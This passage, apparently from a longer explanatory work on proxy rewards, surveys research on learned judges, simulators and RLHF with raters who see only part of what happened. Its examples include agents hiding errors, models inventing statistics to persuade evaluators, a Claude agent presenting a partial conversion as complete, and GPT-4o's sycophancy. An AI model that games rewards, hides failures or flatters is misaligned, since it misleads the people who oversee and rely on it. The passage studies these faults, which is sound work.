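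The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and worse than the models they started from. They may have learned only what failure looks like in one laboratory's recordings. Cropping each picture to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 77.3 to 79.7 per cent, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

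*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of such mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still in the air above the towel it should have been lying on, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot had opened a drawer as instructed. Developers can make a detector stricter. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no, so its developers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80 per cent. This greatly reduced false acceptances, but a stricter threshold usually rejects more good attempts too.

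A robot's own report of success can be wrong almost half the time. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated attempts at each of two tasks, all marked successful, but 48 per cent of the attempts to transfer an object and 32 per cent of the attempts to insert one had failed. The simulation varied the objects' positions and friction, so these are not typical rates for working robots.

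### Training against a learned judge

Before trusting a learned reward, developers usually check that it separates successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often as it trains. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts, opened the upper drawer in 14 per cent and failed in some other way in 69 per cent. Training it against Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight pictures, raised success by 10 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 11. Training it instead against the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open raised success by 14 points and hardly changed wrong-drawer failures. Training against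 RoboReward's model had much the same effect as training against Robometer.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and other failures about 0.18. A random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time, largely because most failures were of the low-scoring kind. A success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time.

The effect on training follows from a standard formula. If training maximises the reward but pays a penalty for changing the robot's behaviour, the best policy multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to 100 per cent. Here r is the attempt's score, and a larger β means gentler training. Suppose every attempt receives the average score for its type. With β at 0.5, chosen to match the observed fall in other failures, the shares change as follows:

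| | Before training | Formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Failed and opened the wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Failed in another way | 69% | 47% | 48% |

A wrong-drawer attempt therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores below a success. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent, and in the other two they fell to zero. The rule was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. To apply it, someone has to label between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained robot, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

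Stronger optimisation can also reduce success. In a separate experiment, a training method learned to choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which determined how the arm moved. It came to choose the patterns with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the arm opened the right drawer less often than before training.

Luo and colleagues found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then received little reward. Success rose as much as it did with the simulator's own record, and wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their starting level. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudge the neighbouring drawers.

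Schroeder and colleagues tested a more demanding case, in which robots started with random movements and their only reward was a model's estimate of their progress. When leading general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the judge, the robots quickly found behaviour that scored well without completing the task. With the team's own model as the judge, the robots succeeded on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than ten for each competing model. The real-robot results come from a single training run per task.

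### When the policy changes faster than its judge

A judge that works well at the start of training may later face mistakes it has never seen. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* with VeriFine, a system that alternates between improving a driving model and improving its judge. The driving model watches video from a car, explains what the car should do and predicts a path. The judge scores the explanation, and the driving model trains on the scores.

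The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the first set of test cases, but at only 0.07 on a later set of difficult ones. People and an AI agent then reviewed cases where they disagreed and revised the scoring rules. The people sometimes changed their scores too. The next judge reached 0.74 on the difficult cases. The drop to 0.07 probably overstates the general decline, because the team looked for cases where the judge seemed uncertain or inconsistent.

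A separate judge compared the driving model's explanations with human-written ones, and their average score rose from 60.6 to 71.6 out of 100 over three rounds. The model's predicted paths hardly changed. Their average distance from the human driver's path was 2.14 metres at the start, 2.18 after the first round and 2.12 after the third. The training did not reward the predicted path, and a path that differs from the human driver's can be just as safe. Still, the results give little evidence that the model drives better.

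### Simulators as substitute worlds

A simulator records exactly where every object is, so it can detect without error whether a simulated drawer is open. It can also run many attempts at once without breaking anything. But its physics only approximates the real world, and that approximation becomes part of the proxy the agent optimises.

Suppose a simulator lets a gripper's fingers sink slightly into a peg, then pushes the fingers and peg apart with a large force. Over millions of training attempts, a policy might learn to squeeze the peg by its edge so that this force shoots it into the hole. Even a perfect success detector would accept the attempt, because the simulated peg is in the hole, but the same squeeze would leave a real peg where it was. Developers can vary the friction, weights and positions between attempts, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit one particular setting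 but does not remove errors that all the settings share.

More accurate physics usually takes longer to compute. Zeng and colleagues used two simulators for the same task, pushing a T-shaped block. One models contact in more detail. The other runs many copies of the simulation in parallel, which made it practical to train a demonstrator by trial and error. They treated the results separately because differences in the physics can affect how a pushed object moves.

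The drawer experiment shows how far simulated scores can predict real ones. Luo and colleagues transferred their policies to a real arm without further training and ran 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 8.3% |
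| Robometer | 27.4% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected pictures | 31.3% | 18.3% | 16.0% | 10.8% |

The real arm succeeded only about 60 per cent as often as the simulated one. The simulator was more useful for comparisons. It correctly predicted that all three kinds of training would help, and that only one of them, training on the original pictures, would make the arm open the wrong drawer much more often. That harm shrank less than everything else on the real arm, although with 120 trials the difference could be due to chance. Discounting all the simulated rates by 40 per cent would have predicted 15 per cent wrong-drawer failures instead of 24 per cent.

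Simulated recordings also seem adequate for comparing success detectors. In FailBench, the 13 detectors ranked almost identically on simulated and real recordings (rank correlation 0.95). The simulated recordings were slightly easier to judge and showed smaller differences between detectors.

### What real trials add

Trials on real robots avoid the errors in a simulator's physics, but they take time and wear out equipment. In the Google project, the arm failed less often when the network was trained on more trials. With roughly the first eighth of the data, it failed on 47.5 per cent of its first 30 grasps. The rate fell to 36.7 per cent with a quarter of the data, 25 per cent with half and 17.5 per cent with all of it. Some of the improvement may come from better data as well as more of it, because the arms used newer versions of the network as the project went on, and later attempts were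 longer and succeeded more often.

In a more recent example on the conveyor belt, Li and colleagues kept the main policy fixed and used rewards to train a small additional component that steers it. In the hardest condition, the arm succeeded in none of five trials before this training and 60 per cent of 15 trials after it. For the early version of the policy, the average success rate across all nine conditions rose from 49 per cent to between 64 and 69 per cent, though in some experiments the rate fell in individual conditions. The same version reached 71 per cent with no extra training when it took a new observation after every five actions.

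## When human approval is the feedback

The simulated hand fooled people into thinking it had grasped an object because the picture showed too little depth. People who rate a language model's work often see even less of what happened. They may skim a log or read the agent's own summary without opening the files and programs where the work was done. Developers still train agents to score well on reward models built from such ratings, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

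### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater sees an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The rater then values the attempt at its average value under that belief. Given two attempts, A and B, the rater prefers A with probability:

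1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here V_A and V_B are the values as they seem to the rater, and a larger β means more consistent choices.

If raters saw everything, enough comparisons would reveal the difference in true value between any two attempts, and training could then find the best policy. When they see only part of what happened, their comparisons reveal only how good each attempt looks, so training favours whatever makes the work look best.

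Suppose an agent installs software on the shop's server. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. Normally the log shows an error after a failure and nothing after a success, but the agent can send the error message somewhere nobody reads it. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the installation worked. The agent can also print a showy log that proves a success, but the rater then has to read it, which reduces the real value of the outcome by 0.1.

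| Result | Log | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Quiet | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Success | Showy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Failure | Error shown | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Error hidden | 0 | 0.8 |

The agent gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 0 when it hides a failure. With β at 5, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 98 per cent of the time, although both have a true value of 0. After a success, the showy log raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent prints it and the true value falls from 1 to 0.9.

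Hiding failures also leaves the agent with little reason to avoid them. Suppose an extra check would raise the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, but takes time, for which the rater deducts 0.05. With showy logs, the higher success rate adds 0.36 to the true value. But the reward for a success is only 0.1 more than for a hidden failure, so the higher success rate adds just 0.04 to the agent's reward. This is less than the deduction, so the agent skips the check.

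### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result, both by comparing the trained agent with one that follows the truly best policy. The definitions use two averages. *Overestimation* is how much better the work looks than it is, and *underestimation* is how much worse it looks. An attempt that looks worse than it is counts as zero overestimation, and one that looks better counts as zero underestimation.

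- *Deceptive inflation* means that overestimation is higher than under the best policy, and the work looks better.
- *Overjustification* means that underestimation is lower than under the best policy, and the work is really worse.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation even if the agent does not intend to deceive. Overjustification is harder to recognise as a fault, because the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

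They prove that RLHF must produce at least one of these faults if the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees and there are enough comparisons to learn exactly how good everything looks to the rater. The result also requires that the trained policy looks as good as possible without being the best, and that the best policy does not look as good as possible.

The proof starts from an identity:

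apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so evaluators must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. More overestimation, in work that also looks better, is called deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less underestimation in work that is actually worse.

Suppose half of all installations fail whatever the agent does. An agent that shows its errors and stays quiet after successes has a true value of 0.5, the highest possible, and an apparent value of 0.4. An agent that hides its failures and shows off its successes has a true value of 0.45 and an apparent value of 0.85. Compared with the first agent, it raises overestimation from 0 to 0.4 and lowers underestimation from 0.1 to 0, so it has both faults.

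The theorem does not show how large the faults will be, which depends on what the rater believes. It also assumes that the rater's beliefs do not adapt to the agent. In the example, quiet logs now come only from failures. A rater who knew this would lower the 0.8 to 0, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would give correct feedback on average, though they consider this unrealistic.

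Making the rater more suspicious in general is a worse remedy, because it replaces one fault with the other. If a quiet log leaves the rater 0.3 confident of success instead of 0.8, hiding a failure earns the agent only 0.3. But proof of success then raises the rater's confidence by 0.7, so the agent will give up almost 0.7 of real value to provide it. Lang and colleagues simulated similar choices about installing software, and the agent's behaviour switched almost exactly where their theory predicted. Their argument also applies to methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

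### When a model of the rater helps

Developers who know what the rater believes after each kind of log can work backwards from the ratings to the true values. In the example, let V be the value of a quiet success and H the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure at zero. The rater gives a quiet log 0.8, so:

0.8 × V + 0.2 × H = 0.8

If the developers also know that a hidden failure is worth no more than a visible one, H is 0 and V must be 1. They can then reward real successes and give hidden failures no reward, provided that the training process has access to the full record, which the rater cannot see.

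Without that extra knowledge, the ratings are consistent with many values of V and H. V could be 1 and H 0, or V could be 0.75 and H 1, in which case the agent ought to fail and hide the failure. Collecting more ratings of quiet logs cannot show which values are right, because the rater would make the same choices either way. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. A different kind of observation can remove it. If the rater also scores a showy success at 0.9, and the developers know that reading the log subtracts 0.1 from the score, then V is 1 and H is 0.

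In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that modelled the rater's limited view found it in three. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the agent still hid its errors. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

If there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. Finding out those beliefs is harder, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every line of a log with thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features they care about. Where ambiguity remains, modelling the beliefs correctly isn't necessarily safer than maximising how good the work looks. Their paper describes a case in which some values that fit all the feedback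 lead to worse results.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. In each setting, people judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without being told which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

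| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted, before | Wrong work accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The false acceptance rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder tasks do not explain the increase. With two possible answers, random guessing would accept half of the wrong ones, so after training the evaluators were worse than chance at rejecting them.

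Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterwards they were more consistent, and in one case the model invented statistics that persuaded an evaluator. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the earlier version typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

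In the programming part of the experiment, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each task instead of for human approval, because there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63). The result therefore shows that a model trained to pass a few simple tests also passes the checks of people who evaluate programs in much the same way.

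As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The misleading answers were therefore largely due to gaps in the original rewards, not to reinforcement learning in general. The models are old and the time limits were tight, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems or to careful reviewers.

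Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, is based on one practitioner's observations rather than an experiment. The writer often ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (since replaced by newer models) unattended on very difficult projects, and found that they oversold unfinished work and played down problems, mostly on tasks that are hard to check automatically.

In one case, the writer asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could be interrupted at various points. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the writer asked directly whether it had converted the program, the agent said it had not.

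The answer to that question was useful feedback and easy to get, and direct questions reportedly usually got honest answers. Reviews by a second copy of the model were less reliable. The reviewer often believed the first agent's claims unless it was told what kind of cheating to look for. In the worst cases, reviews and tailored instructions solved roughly 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of another.

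The writer suspects that training rewarded hard-to-check work for looking complete, which would be deceptive inflation. However, the writer had no access to the training data and acknowledges that limited ability may explain some of the failures. The tasks were also unusual, and the estimates are impressions rather than counts. The writer gives a 70 per cent chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on similarly difficult tasks, but expects it to persist where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

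### Judging after the consequences

A rating given straight after a conversation may also differ from the one the same person would give a month later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

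OpenAI had explained in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the GPT-4o update and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is the company's own diagnosis of one update, so it cannot show how much of the change in the model's behaviour came from the ratings. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, since people may remain pleased with advice that harmed them, but measuring it gives the effects of bad advice more time to appear.

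*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of waiting by simulating the consequences. Its chatbot advised shoppers who could not see all the features of three products. A decision scored 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A larger language model played the shopper during training. With *immediate feedback*, it rated each conversation as soon as the conversation ended. With *hindsight feedback*, it made a decision and saw a simulation of what happened next before giving its rating. When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, ratings kept rising while the true value of the decisions fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it.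 The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants gave one rating right after the conversation and another after those who bought something had learned whether it met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
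|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same first ratings, but people who used the one trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were imaginary and a model produced the ratings used in training, so the study doesn't show how much hindsight would help with real customers.

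Hindsight works here because it removes the reward for hiding a failure. In the installation example, a rater who tries the software before scoring it gives a hidden failure 0 instead of 0.8, and a success can score well without a showy log. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because what the chatbot says cannot influence the simulated result. But its recommendations can. If a simulator wrongly treated every television of one brand as 8K, training would favour recommending that brand. A simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution against a list of product features, but simulating whether it will still work in five years is much harder.

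### Which failures users notice

People who use an agent at work often see the consequences of its actions without any simulation. If a coding assistant breaks a program, its user may see the program crash a minute later and complain in the next message. After a quiet log, the user may put the probability that the program works at 0.8, but that estimate soon changes when the software doesn't run. This is a good reason to doubt that human feedback must reward appearances.

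The Qwen team used this kind of feedback in *The Verification Horizon*. They collected 125,528 records of senior software engineers at their company using a coding assistant in their daily work. Another language model labelled the engineers' reactions in 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response. After excluding messages that only set the initial task, the team found that 76.6 per cent of reactions were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. When the assistant did well, engineers usually moved on to their next request without praising it.

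The team compared three ways of training on these records. Plain imitation copied all of the assistant's behaviour, whether or not the engineers had liked it. A second method gave slightly less weight to copying the parts that drew complaints. The third, *Span-KTO*, made approved behaviour more likely and rejected behaviour less likely, and copied the neutral parts as usual.

| Benchmark | Plain imitation | Span-KTO |
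|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (the company's own software tasks) | 14.8% | 28.1% |

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks the team tried. It used the same conversations as plain imitation, so the engineers' reactions contained useful information about the quality of the work. Simply leaving out the parts that drew complaints lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, probably because an attempt that ends in a complaint still contains a lot of competent work.

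Training on people's reactions improved scores on separate coding tasks, which is evidence against a strong form of the worry about human approval, that training on it only makes an assistant more persuasive. The comparison doesn't show whether people's reactions were better than other rewards, such as test results. Several of the benchmarks also rely on tests, so they would miss much of what tests miss.

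The engineers' complaints also cover only the failures they noticed. The assistant had carried out the work wrongly in 56.6 per cent of the negative rounds and had misunderstood the request in another 21.1 per cent. Engineers can often spot these problems within the same conversation. But a checkout that sends out fractions of a penny may look fine to the engineer who asked for it, and the customers whose payments fail are not part of the conversation. Security holes can go unnoticed for longer, and an engineer who finds one months later may not know which session caused it.

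The Qwen team did not measure how many failures the engineers missed. Suppose that one neutral round in ten contained an unnoticed failure, and that every complaint was justified. In 1,000 rounds, 200 failures would draw complaints and about 77 would not, so 28 per cent of all failures would go unreported. Span-KTO would make failures like the 200 less likely but would train the model to copy the 77, because it treats them as ordinary neutral work. Over time, users would notice a smaller share of the remaining failures. Complaints would then fall faster than failures, making the assistant look more reliable than it was.

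## Research, business and medicine: outcomes that come late or not at all

An engineer can often run a program a minute after an agent writes it. A researcher may need months to find out whether an idea works, a new shop may take years to pay back its costs, and a doctor may never learn whether a drug lengthened a particular patient's life. In the meantime, people in these fields rely on quicker signals, such as a reviewer's opinion, a week's sales or a heart trace. In a few cases, someone later measured the outcome itself or something closer to it.

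### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and gave the model's ideas higher scores. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether those ideas also led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics that researcher preferred. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the agent.

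| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas: proposal | People's ideas: finished project | Model's ideas: proposal | Model's ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but that difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's proposals looked better than they were, but only weak evidence that people had better ideas.

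Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. In six of the model's proposals, the researchers replaced an expensive plan, such as having native speakers judge the output, with automatic scoring. Leaving these six out did not change the conclusion. The researchers received their ideas at random, so the disappointing results were not due to picking the top scorers on a noisy measure.

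Experts' ratings of proposals would have been a poor signal for training a model to write them, because scores from before and after the ideas were carried out correlated only weakly in most cases. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative. However, the sample is small, all the ideas were about ways of prompting a model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old. The later ratings are also a proxy, since experts can like a paper whose findings turn out to be wrong or useless.

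### Research agents with plenty of criticism

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out whole research projects on two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate computing time for experiments, and internet access. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

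These agents did get feedback. A second copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished paper, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts found. For instance, one agent tried a few ways of detecting when data had changed and concluded that no method of that kind could work. The human expert called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own reviewer had made the same objection.

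The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews listed the worst faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

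Most of this looks like an inability to use feedback, but the feedback also had gaps. The reviews showed that a draft was poor without identifying a better line of research, and they tended to be milder than the experts' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the automatic reviewers recognised quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

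Under pressure for acceptance, the agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the experiments failed, rather than inventing good results. The researchers found no significant reward hacking in the logs or code, although seven of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting. This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent will always exploit a proxy when it cannot see the outcome.

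The study covered only two questions, so it gives little evidence of how often agents would fail. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, except that this agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

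### Agents that run shops

A shop's results are easier to define, because the owner can count the money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. The agent chose the stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves.

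Several of the agent's mistakes were errors of ability, because it had the information it needed. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. Another customer questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of the shop's customers. The agent agreed and said it would stop issuing discount codes, but resumed within days.

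Other losses were harder for the agent to notice. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, and sold them at a loss. A customer who gets a bargain has no reason to complain, so the sale looked like a success. In the second phase of the trial, described in Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (2025), the stock system always showed what the agent had paid for each item, and the agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent also received newer models and better tools over the same period, so the effect of each change is uncertain, but Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most useful.

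The company also added a second agent as a manager, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item, whereas a discount gave up only part of it. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have thought the manager was very successful. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

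Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. It supplied $100,000 for a shop in San Francisco and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day but found someone at the last minute. In Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). When staff pointed out the problem, the agent suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. One of the company's founders told Newser that the agent probably made the café's ordering mistakes because its limited memory made it forget what it had already bought. These are mostly errors of ability too, and people noticed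 them quickly.

It is harder to tell whether such a business is doing well, because sales can look healthy while the money runs out. In May 2026, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The same month, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget. Andon Labs' own *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) labels the $14,000 that its vending machines had taken in as "total sales (not profits)".

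Sales records also omit customers who found nothing to buy. Suppose 50 people a day want a cinnamon bun and the café stocks 20. The till records 20 sales, and an agent that orders whatever sold yesterday will never order more. If a delivery then brings only 10, the agent will order 10 from then on. With no buns in stock, the till records no sales, just as it would if nobody liked them. The agent can learn how many people want one only by stocking more than it expects to sell, which means spending money on buns that may go unsold.

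The real café may have had a problem of this kind. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) describes a reporter's visit after Andon Labs had switched the agent from Google's Gemini to GPT-5.5. The new version counted stock down to the box and asked staff why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns, but it had not bought any buns that day, and most of the menu was unavailable. One visit does not show that the new model was worse overall.

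*When an AI agent opens a new store* reported that the San Francisco shop had taken only $2,000, or about eight days' rent. One founder suggested in it that the agent could do each task but lacked some "strategic element". In September 2026, a headline on Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* still described the shop as having no customers and "losing money fast". The losses clearly show that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the location, the products or the prices. Nobody can tell how much of the loss is the agent's fault, because there is only one shop and no human manager is running a similar one.

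### Drugs that improved the heart trace

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors could confirm this within days using a portable recorder. Many doctors therefore prescribed the drugs, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this hope. Its researchers first gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo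 (3.5 per cent).

Doctors could see when a patient died, but they would hardly have noticed the harm from their own patients alone. At these rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths without the drugs and 1.7 with them. The patients had damaged hearts, so one or two deaths would not have seemed strange, and on every heart trace the treatment appeared to be working. To detect the harm, doctors needed to compare their patients with a group of similar patients who had not taken the drugs.

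Medical researchers call a measure that replaces the outcome in a trial a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for one. A valid surrogate has to predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the patient's outcome. Irregular beats fail this test. Suppose that suppressing them prevents one death per 100 patients, but the drug causes six by provoking a different, fatal rhythm. The heart trace shows the benefit of suppression, but the net effect is five extra deaths per 100 patients. The original correlation between irregular beats and death could still be real, since it describes untreated patients and not the effects of the drug.

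Fleming and DeMets collected many such failures in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (1996). They explain that a measure may accompany a disease without causing the harm, or that a treatment may affect the patient in ways the measure misses. Researchers can test a surrogate better by checking, across many randomised trials, whether treatments that improve it more also improve the outcome more. Blood pressure does fairly well on this test, but such evidence covers only the kinds of treatment already tried. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol substantially, but in a trial of about 15,000 people published in 2007, 93 people died on the drug and 59 without it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which a cholesterol test does not measure.

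### An algorithm that predicted cost

Some American health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from a dedicated nurse. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

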